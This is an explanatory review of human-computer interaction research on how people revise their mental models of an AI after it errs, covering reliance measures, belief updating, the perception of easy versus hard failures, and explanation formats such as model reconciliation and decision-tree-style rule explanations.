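# How people revise their understanding of an AI after it makes a mistake, and which explanation formats help

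## What is a mental model of an AI, and what counts as recovering from its mistake?

People who work with an AI system form expectations about what it will do and when they can rely on it. When the system makes a mistake, they have to deal with the wrong answer and decide what the mistake implies about the next case. Researchers in human-computer interaction and explainable AI (the field that develops ways to show people why an AI acted as it did) study both problems, mostly through short experiments with games, quiz questions and simulated vehicles. They use the word "recovery" for several different outcomes, which makes their results easy to misread.

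In *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023) asked online workers to predict what a simulated car would do on a three-lane highway. Some workers first watched the car drive for a minute until it hit another car, while others watched it reach the finish line. Each worker then saw eight seconds of the same car in different traffic and chose its next action from five options. The car followed the same driving rules in both videos, so the crash resulted from those rules and not from a malfunction. To predict the car's next action correctly, a viewer has to work out something about those rules.

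The driving rules are the car's *policy*, the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each situation. The viewer's *mental model* is her working picture of how the AI decides and when it fails, which she uses to predict what it will do. The term comes from cognitive psychology. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a mental model as an internal representation that people build by interacting with a system, starting from what they already know and expect. The highway viewer has probably driven a car or ridden in one, so she begins with a picture of sensible driving that may have little in common with this car's policy. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the explainable-AI literature, a good mental model covers a system's limits as well as its normal operation.

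A wrong mental model can cause harm even when nothing visibly fails. Sanchez and colleagues describe a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in a project's .gitignore (files that version-control software should skip). The programmer may then unknowingly send sensitive data to an outside company.

*Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) requires a *human-AI team* to have one or more people and one or more AI agents who depend on each other in pursuing shared objectives. Laboratory studies commonly use a minimal version, in which the AI makes a recommendation and one person accepts or overrules it. The highway viewer can't overrule the car by taking the wheel, so her answers show what she expects it to do, but not whether she would have stopped it.

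An explanation may improve the viewer's expectations. The *explanation format* is the form in which the reasons appear, such as a paragraph of text, a piece of code, a heat map, a probability, or a decision tree (a branching series of tests in which each path ends in an action). Explanations also differ in scope, and Merry, Riddle and Warren (2021) set out the usual distinction in *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence*. A *local* explanation covers one decision, such as why the car moved left just before the crash. A *global* explanation covers the whole policy, including decisions the car has yet to make. Global explanations are harder to produce, since anyone who can explain every decision can also explain a single one, but not the reverse. A local explanation of the crash is short, but the viewer has to guess how much of it applies to the next clip.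 A global explanation covers the next clip, provided she can find the part that applies.

### The error boundary

The simplest formal mental model comes from Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. They write it as a function:

m: x → {T, F}

Here x is a case that the AI has to handle, and m(x) is T if the person trusts the AI to get that case right and F if not. Their example is a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will return to hospital after discharge. After a year with the system she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients, so m(x) = T for every elderly x. (A software update can make that belief false overnight.)

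This is a thin sort of mental model. It has no degrees of trust and no account of why the AI succeeds or fails. What it does allow is a direct comparison with the facts, and for that Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, define a second function:

f: (x, h(x)) → {T, F}

Here, h(x) is the AI's recommendation in case x, and f is T when that recommendation is correct. The *error boundary*, defined by f, separates the cases the AI gets right from those it gets wrong. It differs from the decision boundary, which separates the AI's possible answers. The hospital system's decision boundary separates patients it expects to return from those it doesn't, and the system can be right or wrong about patients on either side.

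The team does worse when m and f disagree. If m(x) is T and f is F, the person accepts a wrong answer, which is *over-reliance*. If m(x) is F and f is T, the person overrules a right one, which is *under-reliance*. These errors are seldom equally harmful, and Bansal and colleagues deliberately made their penalties unequal in an assembly-line game where workers labeled objects as defective or not, with recommendations from an AI called Marvin. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16, and pressing "compute" always gave the right label but earned nothing. Overruling a correct recommendation therefore meant forgoing 4 cents, a quarter of the loss from accepting a wrong one.

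With these payoffs, accepting is worthwhile only when Marvin's chance of being right exceeds 80%, since 4 × 0.8 = 16 × 0.2. In the experiments on updates, Bansal and colleagues set Marvin's initial accuracy at 80%, so a worker who accepted everything or computed everything would earn nothing on average. They also generated the true labels at random, so nobody could become good at spotting defects, and workers could profit only by learning where Marvin failed.

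One worker learned in stages that Marvin failed on every small circle. After a costly mistake, the worker began to overrule Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its answers on small blue ones, losing money several times. The worker eventually overruled it on the blue ones too, then made another mistake on a red one before treating all small circles alike. Most of the wrong decisions came before round 45. Bansal and colleagues call the belief that Marvin failed only on small red circles over-fitted. Such a belief leaves a person trusting the AI where it fails. The opposite error, which they call over-generalised, would be to distrust every small object and so overrule good answers. A single failure on a small red circle is compatible with either belief and with the correct one.

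Each of those shifts is a *model revision*, a change in the person's picture of the AI that follows new evidence and alters their predictions about later cases. Workers could revise their models here because Marvin's failures consistently followed a rule. When the researchers made it fail on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't, the share of workers making the best choice stayed near half and improved little over time. Marvin dates from 2019 and was a stand-in for a real AI, with errors chosen by the researchers. In their 2026 survey of the field, Gonzalez and colleagues claim only that conspicuous AI errors can sometimes help people learn when to rely on a system.

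### Three outcomes that studies call recovery

The narrowest outcome is overruling, where the person rejects the AI's wrong answer in the case at hand and chooses the right one. *Error recovery* is the natural name for this. Rejection alone isn't enough, because the person may replace one wrong answer with another.

Other studies test whether the viewer can correctly predict, after the crash, what the car will do in the next stretch of traffic. If she can now but could not before, she has revised her mental model.

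In research on robots and chatbots, recovery often means restored trust. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a study of social chatbots, uses "error recovery" to mean a chatbot regaining credibility after a false statement. *When Robots Say No* (2025) lists four strategies from the robotics literature: apologies, denials, promises and explanations. Researchers judge all four by how much trust they restore.

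A person can achieve any one of these without the others. Suppose Marvin has just mislabelled a small red circle. One worker, annoyed, presses "compute" for the rest of the session, which overrules every later mistake without teaching her where Marvin fails. Another worker reads an apology on the screen and rates Marvin as highly as before. His trust has recovered, but he accepts Marvin's wrong answer on the next small circle and loses another 16 cents.

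A person can correctly predict what an AI will do and still fail to overrule it when it is wrong. This could happen to the viewer in the highway example if she had a steering wheel. She has learned that the car moves left whenever the vehicle ahead is slow, so she foresees the lane change, but she lets it happen because she does not notice that the gap is too small. In the notation above, she knows h(x) but not f. To get from h(x) to f, she needs her own judgement of the right action, which an explanation of the car's policy does not supply.

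*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. They saw functionally identical models that differed in how many inputs they used and in whether their workings were visible. People who saw a transparent model with few inputs were better at working out what it would predict, but no better at following its predictions when doing so would have helped. Transparency also made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

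A later study of a language-model writing assistant supports the same conclusion. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write cover letters with an assistant that had been set up to occasionally offer ungrammatical suggestions. Some participants saw a video on how to use the assistant, and others saw one that also explained how it worked. Those who saw the second video understood the assistant better, but their letters contained more grammatical errors and they tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions. The study was small, deliberately recruited people with little experience of such tools, and tested understanding rather than prediction. Still, participants needed little knowledge of language models to spot the errors, as long as they kept checking for them. Rismani and colleagues suspect that viewers of the second video checked less because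 they felt well informed.

### How researchers measure each outcome

To measure overruling, researchers usually ask for two answers. The person decides alone, sees the AI's advice, and may then switch. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI advice when they should, and found this two-step procedure in 20 of them. When the AI is wrong, there are four possible outcomes:

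| Person's first answer | AI's advice | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person held out against the AI |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The AI drew the person away from a right answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The person escaped both errors |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The person followed the AI, or simply made a mistake of her own |

The last row is traditionally counted as over-reliance, though the person may have ignored the advice altogether. A newer measure, relative self-reliance, avoids this problem by including only cases in which the person started out right and the AI was wrong. But this leaves out the third row, which is arguably the clearest case of recovery in the table. The switch rate (the share of answers that people change after seeing the advice) and the agreement rate (the share on which they side with the AI) are cruder because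 they don't account for who was right.

Answer switching also measures each case separately. Someone who keeps her own answer when the AI gives a wrong one may have learned where the AI fails, or may just have been confident about that question. Raees and Papangelis note that few studies follow how reliance develops over time.

Prediction tasks measure the mental model more directly. Tambwekar and Gombolay had participants predict the car's actions without an explanation and then with one, and rate their confidence each time. The gain measures *simulatability*, how well a person can predict the AI's behaviour with the help of an explanation. It isolates the effect of the explanation but not the effect of seeing the crash, because nobody made a prediction before watching the first video. A direct test of revision would need predictions on comparable cases before and after the error, which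 few studies collect.

Researchers also use interviews, thinking aloud, drawings and card sorting to study mental models. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviewed 88 studies that elicit mental models and found both the concept and the methods fragmented. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues point out that each method rests on its own assumptions about what a mental model is, which makes results hard to compare. A drawing can reveal beliefs that prediction questions miss, but researchers can check a prediction against the agent's actual behaviour.

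Answers to a trust questionnaire can't easily be marked right or wrong. The highway participants rated statements such as "I trust this explainable agent" and "This explainable agent is reliable", and it is hard to say what the correct rating would be for a car that crashes in one video and finishes in another. A return to the level of trust before the error is good only if the AI deserved that level. If the fault is still there, the person's mental model may have become less accurate while their trust rating rose. The review *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* adds that many experiments never build a definition of trust into their design, which leaves it unclear what their ratings measure.

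Trust ratings carry some information about behaviour. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, people who trusted the system more also followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Following the advice is only desirable when it is right. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students cited hallucinations and weak mathematics as reasons to distrust AI answers, but still relied on them heavily.

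Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured ratings and behaviour in the same people. Undergraduates discussed five reasoning questions with a language model. For one group, the model argued for the wrong answer to each of the first four questions, and the students saw the correct answer after every conversation. At the end they rated the assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them had adopted its answer to the fifth question.

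That figure comes from a fifth question on which each student had felt unsure, so chance alone would have produced a switch about 40% of the time, and the assistant's answer was correct for roughly half the students. When Jones and colleagues repeated the test with questions that people had answered correctly and with high confidence, adoption after the same run of errors fell to 21%. How far people followed a discredited assistant depended heavily on how sure they were of their own answer, which a rating of the assistant does not measure.

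## What do people conclude when they see an AI fail and get no explanation?

A viewer who watches the highway car crash and gets no explanation might conclude that the car drives worse in general than she thought, or that it drives badly in this kind of traffic but as well as she thought elsewhere. The crash is consistent with both conclusions, but they lead to different predictions for the next clip.

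People come up with their own explanations. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, about 11% of users' comments on a factual error attributed it to missing or outdated knowledge, and 12% blamed the user's own input. Users who suspect missing knowledge should expect more errors on related questions, but those who blame a badly worded prompt have little reason to.

### One estimate or two

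An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose Anna and Ben use the same AI to read invoices, some typed and some handwritten. Each represents their belief about its success rate with a Beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), as if they had already seen *a* successes and *b* failures. The average estimate is *a* / (*a* + *b*). Each new success adds 1 to *a*, and each new failure adds 1 to *b*.

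Anna keeps one estimate for all invoices. Ben keeps one for each kind. Then the AI misreads a handwritten invoice.

| | Before the error | Handwritten, after | Typed, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (one estimate) | Beta(8, 2) = 0.80 | Beta(8, 3) = 0.73 | Beta(8, 3) = 0.73 |
| Ben (two estimates) | Beta(4, 1) = 0.80 for each kind | Beta(4, 2) = 0.67 | Beta(4, 1) = 0.80 |

What Anna and Ben do next depends on how serious a mistake would be. If an invoice is worth checking whenever the AI's chance of being right is below 75%, Anna now checks every invoice and Ben checks only the handwritten ones. If the cut-off is 70%, Ben still checks only the handwritten ones, but Anna checks nothing, not even handwritten ones. Anna also regains confidence too easily. After the AI gets four typed invoices right, her estimate of its accuracy returns to 12/15, or 0.80, for handwritten invoices too, although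 she has seen no new evidence about them.

Ben may be wrong. If the misreading was a fluke, he has split his evidence needlessly and has less for each group. He also had to guess that handwriting was the cause, when it could have been the currency or a coffee stain. The worker who thought Marvin failed only on small red circles made a similar guess and lost money on the blue ones.

Real people seem to fall between Anna and Ben. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with one simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The researchers scripted the AI's answers, so its accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks. Participants who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher started the next about 3 to 4 points higher. Someone like Anna would carry over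 nearly all 10 points, and someone like Ben almost none. Biswas and colleagues also cite earlier work by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms.

Within each task, people revised their beliefs in the right direction, but at only about half the rate that Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability given new evidence) prescribes. This makes it harder to work out what people learned from an error. At half that rate, Ben's estimate for handwritten invoices would fall from 0.80 to 0.73, the same estimate Anna reaches at the full rate. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to ask about typed invoices as well.

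### Two experiments on what people do after an error

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether people's reliance on an AI depends on which tasks it gets wrong. The 577 American participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from text prompts. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then saw eight new diagrams and bid for the chance to use the tool on each. A correct diagram earned them 50 cents.

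The bidding rules gave people a reason to bid what they thought the tool was worth. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who bid at least that much paid the price (not the bid) and used the tool. People risked missing a good deal if they bid too low and overpaying if they bid too high. If a person is indifferent to risk, a bid of 25 cents therefore suggests that she thinks the tool has about an even chance of succeeding.

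The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance:

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| More errors lower the bids | Held: average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five errors |
| Errors on easy tasks lower bids more than errors on hard ones | Not supported: 23 against 25 cents, a gap that chance could explain |
| This gap grows when there are several errors | Not supported |
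| Three easy errors do at least as much damage as five hard ones, within 5 cents | Held |
| One easy error does at least as much damage as three hard ones, within 5 cents | Narrowly missed |

The fourth result is weaker than it looks because going from three errors to five lowered bids by only about 2 cents overall. A 5-cent allowance would probably have covered that difference even if difficulty had no effect.

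Bids also varied surprisingly little. Risk-neutral participants who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen would have bid 45, 35 or 25 cents, a spread of 20 cents, but the actual spread was only 6 cents. This may be partly because participants had to write their own prompts in the second phase, and some may have doubted their ability to do so.

Average bids can't show whether people reasoned like Anna or like Ben. Suppose a participant saw the tool fail on simple diagrams and concluded that it was bad at them. She would bid less on the two easy diagrams among the eight new ones, so her average would hardly change. She might have learned more than a participant who cut every bid by 3 cents, and still look less affected. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an odd pattern of errors as long as they can see it clearly, and both patterns in this experiment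 were fairly easy to see. They propose testing errors that follow a less visible rule.

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, followed the same people across a series of cases. A DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the information a person receives. Each of the 377 participants looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that the person pictured was over 21. An AI assistant then gave its own answer, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and the participant could revise their estimate. The AI was right about 76% of the time, and the participants' first answers were right about 62% of the time. Participants did not learn the correct age after any photograph.

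Participants got no feedback, so they had to judge for themselves whether the AI was wrong. The researchers therefore counted a round as an "obvious" AI mistake when a participant was at least 90% sure, the AI contradicted her, and her confidence then changed by no more than 5 points. She also had to have changed her mind at least once before. After these 3,122 rounds, participants revised their answer on the next photograph 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% otherwise.

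Differences between the participants being compared explain most of the apparent halving in people's willingness to listen after one blatant error. A round counts as an obvious mistake only if the participant barely changed their belief, so the method selects people who seldom change their beliefs anyway. When Kovach and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants, the round, and the combination of advice and initial belief, the gap in willingness to listen shrank to 0.7 percentage points, which is compatible with no effect. A related measure, how far people moved toward the advice, still showed a small drop.

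Even a large drop would have shown that participants were less willing to follow advice, not that their understanding of the AI had changed. Suppose a participant decides that the AI overestimates the age of anyone wearing heavy make-up. If the next face has none, she follows the advice as before, and the measure records no reaction to the error. Another participant, who is just fed up, ignores the next recommendation, and the measure records a strong reaction, even though the AI may have been right in the round that annoyed him.

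Participants often doubted themselves when the AI contradicted them. Among those who had put the chance of "over 21" at 10% or less, the average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8% after the AI said "over 21". People who are persuaded by an error can't learn from it where the AI fails.

### Why failures on easy tasks weigh more

The diagram experiment found no effect of difficulty, which was surprising because earlier studies had found one. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, showed people 30 sentences from descriptions of laptops and jackets, each with a label from a fictitious classifier. Some sentences were easy to classify ("it needs to have lots of pockets and a hood too"), some difficult, and some impossible ("I am going to buy a new cheap one"). Three versions of the classifier each made eight mistakes, so each was 73% accurate. Participants estimated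 the accuracy at 66% when the mistakes fell on easy sentences, 73% when they fell on difficult ones and 78% when they fell on impossible ones.

Much of this probably depends on whether people notice a mistake, since they can hardly hold it against the classifier otherwise. Eight of the ten labels were wrong in both the easy and the impossible set of sentences. Participants agreed with 21% of the labels on the easy sentences, almost exactly the share that was correct, but with 67% on the impossible ones. Several said that they sided with the label when in doubt.

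To test whether easy mistakes also weigh more when people know about them, Dreyfuss and Raux (*Human Learning about AI*, 2024) revealed which answers to school maths problems were wrong. They argue that people judge an AI much as they would judge a student, taking failure on an easy problem as a stronger sign of low ability than failure on a hard one.

Suppose, for example, that strong students miss an easy problem 2% of the time and weak students miss it 20% of the time. Strong students miss a hard problem 50% of the time, and weak students miss it 80% of the time. A teacher who starts with a 50% estimate that a student is strong should lower it to 9% if the student misses the easy problem (0.02 / 0.22), but only to 38% if the student misses the hard one (0.50 / 1.30).

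This is sound reasoning about students. The trouble starts when people apply it to an AI and use human difficulty to decide which problems are easy. Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection and write it as:

perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × actual AI difficulty

Here λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (the person assumes that whatever is hard for people is equally hard for the AI).

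In the experiment, participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved a particular hard problem, saw whether it had solved a different problem, and then estimated again. After a failure, they lowered their estimate more if the failed problem was easy for people. The size of the effect implies that failing a typical easy problem lowered the estimate by about 5 percentage points more than failing a typical hard one. A failure on another hard problem would be better evidence about the problem they were judging, since it is at least the same kind of problem. Participants reacted more to the easy failure, as people would if they were revising a single estimate of ChatGPT's ability.

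Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected nearly 19,000 cases in which someone saw a language model answer one question and then either revised or kept their prediction about another. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't generalise from the first answer and kept their prediction. In a statistical model trained on these responses, the average chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. The statistical model also predicted that getting a basic question about colour right would do little for people's confidence in the AI's chemistry, but getting it wrong would be more likely to change what they expected.

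An error can also seem basic even when the problem isn't easy. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents useless answers from a parenting chatbot. For example, a question about which car seat to buy might get a reply about where to install one, or a reply about baby food. Neither helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake. The less humanlike errors lowered parents' beliefs about the chatbot's performance 80% more than the more humanlike errors did. Of the parents who saw the less humanlike errors, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more humanlike ones.

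This finding may not conflict with the null result for diagrams. An extra drop of 5 percentage points in the perceived chance of success is worth about 2.5 cents when the prize is 50 cents, and Anthis and colleagues chose their sample size to detect differences of about 5 cents. They also found that easy errors did more damage to people's survey ratings of how useful AI is, even though bids showed no clear difference. The effect on reliance isn't established, but the diagram experiment doesn't rule out an effect of the expected size.

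### Is what is hard for people hard for the AI?

In the maths experiment, participants were wrong to assume that problems people find harder would also be harder for the AI. They expected ChatGPT 3.5 to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. When tested in August 2023, it solved 82% of the 414 problems, and its success rate was essentially unrelated to how many people got a problem wrong. A failure on an easy problem was therefore no worse a sign of its ability than a failure on a hard one.

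The same assumption led people to delegate badly even with plenty of feedback. In a second experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, people chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and saw after each choice whether it succeeded. Humans did better on the easy problems (78% against 66%), and the AI did far better on the hard ones (66% against 23%). When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as an impersonal black box. The share who split the work correctly was 55% with the chatbot and 73% with the black box. The groups had fewer than 60 people each, but the result suggests that a humanlike presentation encourages people to reason about an AI as they would about a person.

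ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and later models make far fewer elementary mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 prompts that most people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. But models tended to do worse on the types of task where people did better (a rank correlation of −0.64). This correlation can't be generalized to AI as a whole, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one model had failed and whose original version at least three out of four people had solved.

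Kelly and colleagues' results on consistency matter more for someone interpreting a single error. Each prompt came in four closely related versions. When they required a correct answer on all four versions, four times each, the average for the top five models fell to 85.8%. A model may therefore fail on one version and succeed on the next, or fail and then succeed on the same prompt. Ben's approach assumes that errors fall into kinds a person can recognise, but some of these errors don't. In an older example from Vafa and colleagues, Llama-2, a 2023 model, correctly tracked which players had swapped positions in a football match and then failed on an almost identical question.

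Other recent evidence is mixed. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compares models' errors with nationwide human error rates on ten years of exam mathematics, and finds that the models' failures follow human difficulty to different degrees, depending on model family and capability. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI systems that grade short answers, found no reliable link between how much human graders agreed on a question and how well the AI graded it. Human difficulty may therefore be a fair guide to one model's failures and useless for another's, and a person who has seen one error can't tell which kind of model she is using.

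People expect an AI to find the same tasks difficult as they do, and also to make similar choices. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose in a series of decision problems. Their average predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

### Algorithm aversion and first impressions

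The best-known claim about AI errors predates all of these models. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes preferred to rely on a human forecaster, even though the algorithm was more accurate. They called this algorithm aversion. On the account above, it is an extreme version of Anna's response in which people also fail to ask whether the alternative is any better.

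Steyvers and Kumar (2023) point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that such experiments are limited because participants chose only once between the algorithm and the human, and never learned how their choice turned out. Later studies, in which people made many decisions and could take advice selectively, found no general aversion to algorithms. People adjusted their reliance on the AI according to their own confidence, the AI's stated confidence and its overall performance, and in one study they did nearly as well as the best available strategy. They can make some of these adjustments without feedback, by checking the AI's answers to questions they are sure about.

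People still reject good algorithmic advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public failed to follow correct advice in 45.1% of the relevant cases, and participants from the US Military Academy at West Point in 44.4%. But the researchers counted every rejection as aversion, whatever the reason for it, so these figures don't show that an earlier error put people off. A run of visible errors doesn't always put people off when they are unsure of their own answer, as the students in the experiment by Jones and colleagues showed when they went along with a repeatedly wrong assistant.

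The timing of an error may also affect people's judgement, although it makes no difference in the Beta calculation, where ten answers with one failure give the same estimate whether the failure came first or last. Biswas and colleagues review earlier studies in which first impressions of an AI shaped later reliance, and others in which people gave the most recent outcome too much weight. In their own experiment, participants carried part of their belief into the next task and then revised it slowly, which suggests how an early impression could last. If an AI does badly on the first task someone tries, that person may use it too little on a second task that it handles well.

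## What must an explanation show about a failed decision, and why might a decision tree show it well?

When the AI misread a handwritten invoice, Ben had to guess that the handwriting was to blame. An explanation could have spared him the guess if it had shown which facts the AI used, which test led to the wrong action, what would have changed that action, and which other cases share the fault. A person needs this information to work out what a failed decision implies for later ones.

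Suppose a car drives on a three-lane highway by the following rules. If the gap ahead is 30 m or more, it holds its speed. If the gap is under 30 m, it moves left if the left lane is clear. If the left lane is blocked, it moves right if the right lane is clear. If both lanes are blocked, it holds its speed. One day the gap shrinks to 18 m with both lanes blocked, and the car drives into the vehicle ahead.

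The car used three facts: the length of the gap and whether each of the two neighbouring lanes was clear. It read all three correctly. Its mistake came after checking the right lane, because a "no" there leads it to hold its speed when a sensible driver would brake. The car would have acted differently if either lane had been clear. With a gap of 30 m or more it would still have held its speed, though the extra distance might have prevented the crash. The same fault occurs whenever the gap is short and both lanes are blocked, whether the vehicle ahead is a truck or a motorcycle.

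A viewer who knows all this can expect trouble in dense traffic and still trust the car on an open road. Without this knowledge, she may trust the car less everywhere, as Anna did in the invoice example, or decide that it can't detect trucks.

Lim and Dey drew up a similar list of explanation types, which Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) used in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* to vary the explanations of a music recommender. "Inputs" explanations list the facts the system can use, "why" explanations give the reasons for one decision, and "model" explanations outline how the system decides, which helps a person generalise to other cases. The list also includes "what if" explanations, which show the effect of changing an input, and "certainty" explanations, which give the system's confidence in a decision. Certainty can prompt a person to check an answer, but it doesn't meet any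 of the four needs.

### When the mistake came before the crash

The decision that causes a crash may come before the last one the car makes. Suppose the invented car can brake at 7 metres per second squared, and the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed. If the car is closing on that vehicle at *v* metres per second, it needs a gap of *v*² / (2 × 7) metres to slow to the same speed without hitting it. At 15 metres per second the gap needed is about 16 m, so braking at 18 m would have prevented the crash. At 20 metres per second it is almost 29 m, so braking at 18 m would have been too late. In that case, the failed decision was to hold speed about half a second earlier, when the gap dropped below 30 m.

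The cause may be an even earlier decision. Perhaps twenty seconds earlier the car was behind a slow van in the right lane and, because the middle lane was clear, moved left into a space between two lines of trucks. The move followed the rules and looked harmless at the time.

When an agent makes a series of decisions, a wrong one often isn't apparent right away, and people see its consequences only in hindsight. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) describe this as the *credit assignment problem* in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, the journal version of their highway study. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy by trial and error from rewards and penalties.

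A learning agent has to solve the same problem, and it does so through repetition. One common method passes the penalty for a crash back to earlier actions, shrinking it at each step. With a penalty of 100 and a factor of 0.9, the last action receives the full 100, the one before it 90, and an action ten steps earlier about 35 (100 × 0.9¹⁰). This method is crude because it assigns blame by how soon the crash followed an action, not by whether the action contributed. Over thousands of runs the errors tend to average out, because harmless actions also appear in runs that end well, but a person who has watched only one crash can't average them out this way.

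To find out whether the lane change was to blame, she would have to know what would have happened if the car had stayed behind the van. She can't learn that from an explanation of the policy in any format, because the policy determines what the car does, not how the traffic responds. She would also need a simulation. Without one, it would help to see which rules the car applied at several moments before the crash, not just the last one.

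### Supplying the difference between two models

A viewer who already understands most of the car's rules doesn't need to hear them all again. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) proposed that an explanation should supply the difference between the AI's model and the listener's, and called this *model reconciliation*. The paper objected to explanations that amount to a soliloquy, justifying a plan in terms of the AI's own model regardless of what the listener believes.

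Their example is Fetch, a robot with a mobile base and an arm. Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. A user who doesn't know this expects it to pick up a block, drive to another spot and put the block down. The robot's plan also includes tucking its arm, which looks pointless to her. The explanation only has to tell her that Fetch must tuck its arm before moving. Once she knows this, the robot's plan is also the best one she can find.

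In the notation of Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, Mᴿ is the agent's own model (R stands for robot) and Mᴿₕ is the human's belief about it. If E is the explanation, a set of corrections, then:

Mᴿₕ + E = updated Mᴿₕ

The textbook *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) counts E as an explanation only if the agent's best plan is also the best plan under the updated model. For the invented car, Mᴿ is its set of rules. Suppose the viewer is right about every rule except one, and expects the car to brake when the gap is short and both lanes are blocked. E then contains one correction, that the car holds its speed in that situation. With that correction, she could have predicted the crash.

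People usually have more than one thing wrong, so someone has to decide how much of the difference to explain. Chakraborti and colleagues compare several options, from the whole difference to the shortest set of corrections that makes the plan look best. A full explanation can be very long. The shortest set can leave a misunderstanding in place, as with Fetch, where the user learns about the arm but not the torso. If she later learns that the torso must be low, but not that tucking the arm also lowers it, the robot's plan will look wrong again because it seems to lack a step. A slightly longer explanation would have prevented this. Likewise, a viewer who learns only why the car crashed may not know that it tries the left lane before the right, which she needs to know for the next clip.

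The 2017 version of the theory assumes that the agent has access to the person's model and that the agent's plan is good. Neither assumption fits most failures. After the crash, the viewer is still right that a car in that position *should* brake, and only her prediction of what this car *will* do has to change. Zahedi and colleagues allow for this by adding a model, M\*, that describes the task as it really is. A good explanation of the crash brings Mᴿₕ closer to Mᴿ, and a repair to the car brings Mᴿ closer to M\*.

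Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, drop both assumptions. Their robot is a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with severe motor impairments, who share control of it with the software. When the arm won't do something, the user can ask why, for example why it can't grasp the greenish cup. A language model identifies the object and the action in the question, then searches the robot's records for a mismatch with the user's beliefs, without needing a full description of those beliefs. It checks whether the records include this kind of object, whether the action is available, whether the robot has located the object in the current scene, and whether an unmet condition blocks the action. It stops at the first check that explains the disagreement and gives the user only that explanation.

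The user can then correct the robot. If it explains that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, she can reply that the drawer is closed, and the software updates the robot's record. The explanation changes Mᴿₕ, and her reply changes Mᴿ. The software takes her word, so a mistaken user could introduce a new error. She usually can't teach the robot a new kind of object or a new skill this way, because that often takes an expert.

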